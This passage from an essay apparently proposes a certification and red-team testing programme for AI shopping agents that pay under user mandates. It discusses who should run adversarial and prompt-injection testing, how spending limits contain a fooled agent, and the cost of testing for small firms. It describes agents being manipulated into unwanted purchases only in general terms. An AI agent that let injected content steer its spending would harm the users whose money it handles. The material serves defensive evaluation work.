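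PYMNTS reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation for testing and auditing AI, though developers disagreed about who should evaluate models and how often. These companies know their models best, but they also have a stake in shopping agents. *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (McConvey, 2026) describes Anthropic's. Their organisation could usefully supply attack tools and preserved model versions to a test programme that somebody else controls.

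### Is correct verification enough?

Some people would say that the programme described here is excessive, and that testing whether verifiers check mandates correctly is enough. Their argument is better than it first appears. Nobody certifies that human shoppers can resist misleading advertisements. Banks limit what a card can spend, and the law and the card networks' rules determine who pays when something goes wrong. Agents' payments could be handled the same way. Saleme quotes Uchibeke as saying of a gateway outside the model that "Prompt injection cannot override it." Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance, writing for the World Economic Forum, likewise treats cryptographic proof of a person's authorisation and limits as central to trust in agents. Tests of such checks are also cheap and repeatable, and their results are hard to dispute.

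The verifier's test probably covers most of the risk when the mandate is narrow. If the user has approved a fixed list of groceries at one shop for at most $80, a fooled agent can do little harm. The test covers less of the risk as the mandate becomes looser. If the agent can spend $300 on anything at two supermarkets, its judgment decides what the user gets, and no check of the mandate measures that judgment. Agents are also easier to attack in bulk than human shoppers.

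Another view is that whoever bears the loss should do the testing. A company that pays for every mistake has no reason to want a flattering result, and would keep testing after certification as attacks changed. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't clearly favour testing by the card networks, whose own rules can shift most of a loss to others. On incentives alone, the banks that issue cards and the merchants that absorb losses from disputes have a better claim to set the pass rules.

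Saleme argues that conformance testing "never proves resistance" and that only an outside adversary can show it. Developers attack the weaknesses they have thought of, which they have usually fixed already. Saleme points out that payment terminals are tested in laboratories their makers don't control, and that software for encrypted web connections faces outside attack as well as compatibility tests. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise AI developers to work with independent outside evaluators.

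The attackers should come from outside, but their failure to break a product would not prove it secure, since it depends on skill and time just as an insider's does. Outsiders also can't help decide what a product should refuse. That decision needs banks, merchants and the people who wrote the standard. In a workable division of labour, a standards body would own the rules, card issuers and merchants would help set the limits, independent laboratories would carry out the attacks, and a public institute would check the laboratories.

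### Unsettled specifications and small firms

The most serious objection to starting now is that the specifications keep changing. AP2 replaced much of its first version within about a year, and FIDO may change it again. Certification against the current text could require vendors to implement mistakes that the next draft removes.

But agents are already making purchases, though the text isn't final. According to GLEIF, Visa and Mastercard have been processing payments by agents in production since December 2025. PYMNTS suggests that waiting for one protocol to win may be the biggest mistake a merchant could make. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to make their agent protocols work together. The large schemes may therefore grow more alike, but a tester still has several formats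 to handle.

The programme can avoid much of the problem of changing standards by defining its main tests by outcome. A test that no more than $300 leaves the account would still apply if AP2 or Verifiable Intent were replaced, and only the adapter and the forged mandates would have to change. Until the standards settle, the programme could publish dated test reports instead of certificates. Early reports would also identify sentences in the standards that testers couldn't interpret, while those are still easy to fix.

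Cost is harder to deal with, because four weeks of work by two specialists will cost more than a small developer can easily pay. If card networks favour certified agents, a small developer without certification may lose its customers. GLEIF argues that the economics of verification deserve as much attention as its legal and technical design.

Automated attacks needn't be the expensive part of testing. Five texts with 1,049 attempts each make 5,245 runs, which would cost about $1,050 if each run cost 20 cents. A small firm could save on the human work by building on a wallet and gateway that already have their own test reports, so the laboratory would test only the agent and its connections. The fixed cases should be free for anyone to run. The programme could also scale its fees to the value of the payments an agent handles, with larger companies covering the difference.

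A firm that still can't afford the full test could accept lower limits. If the mandate allows only $50 at one shop for an exact list of products, a fooled agent can do so little harm that the fixed cases and a short automated attack may be enough. The firm could raise the limit once it has the revenue to pay for human attackers.
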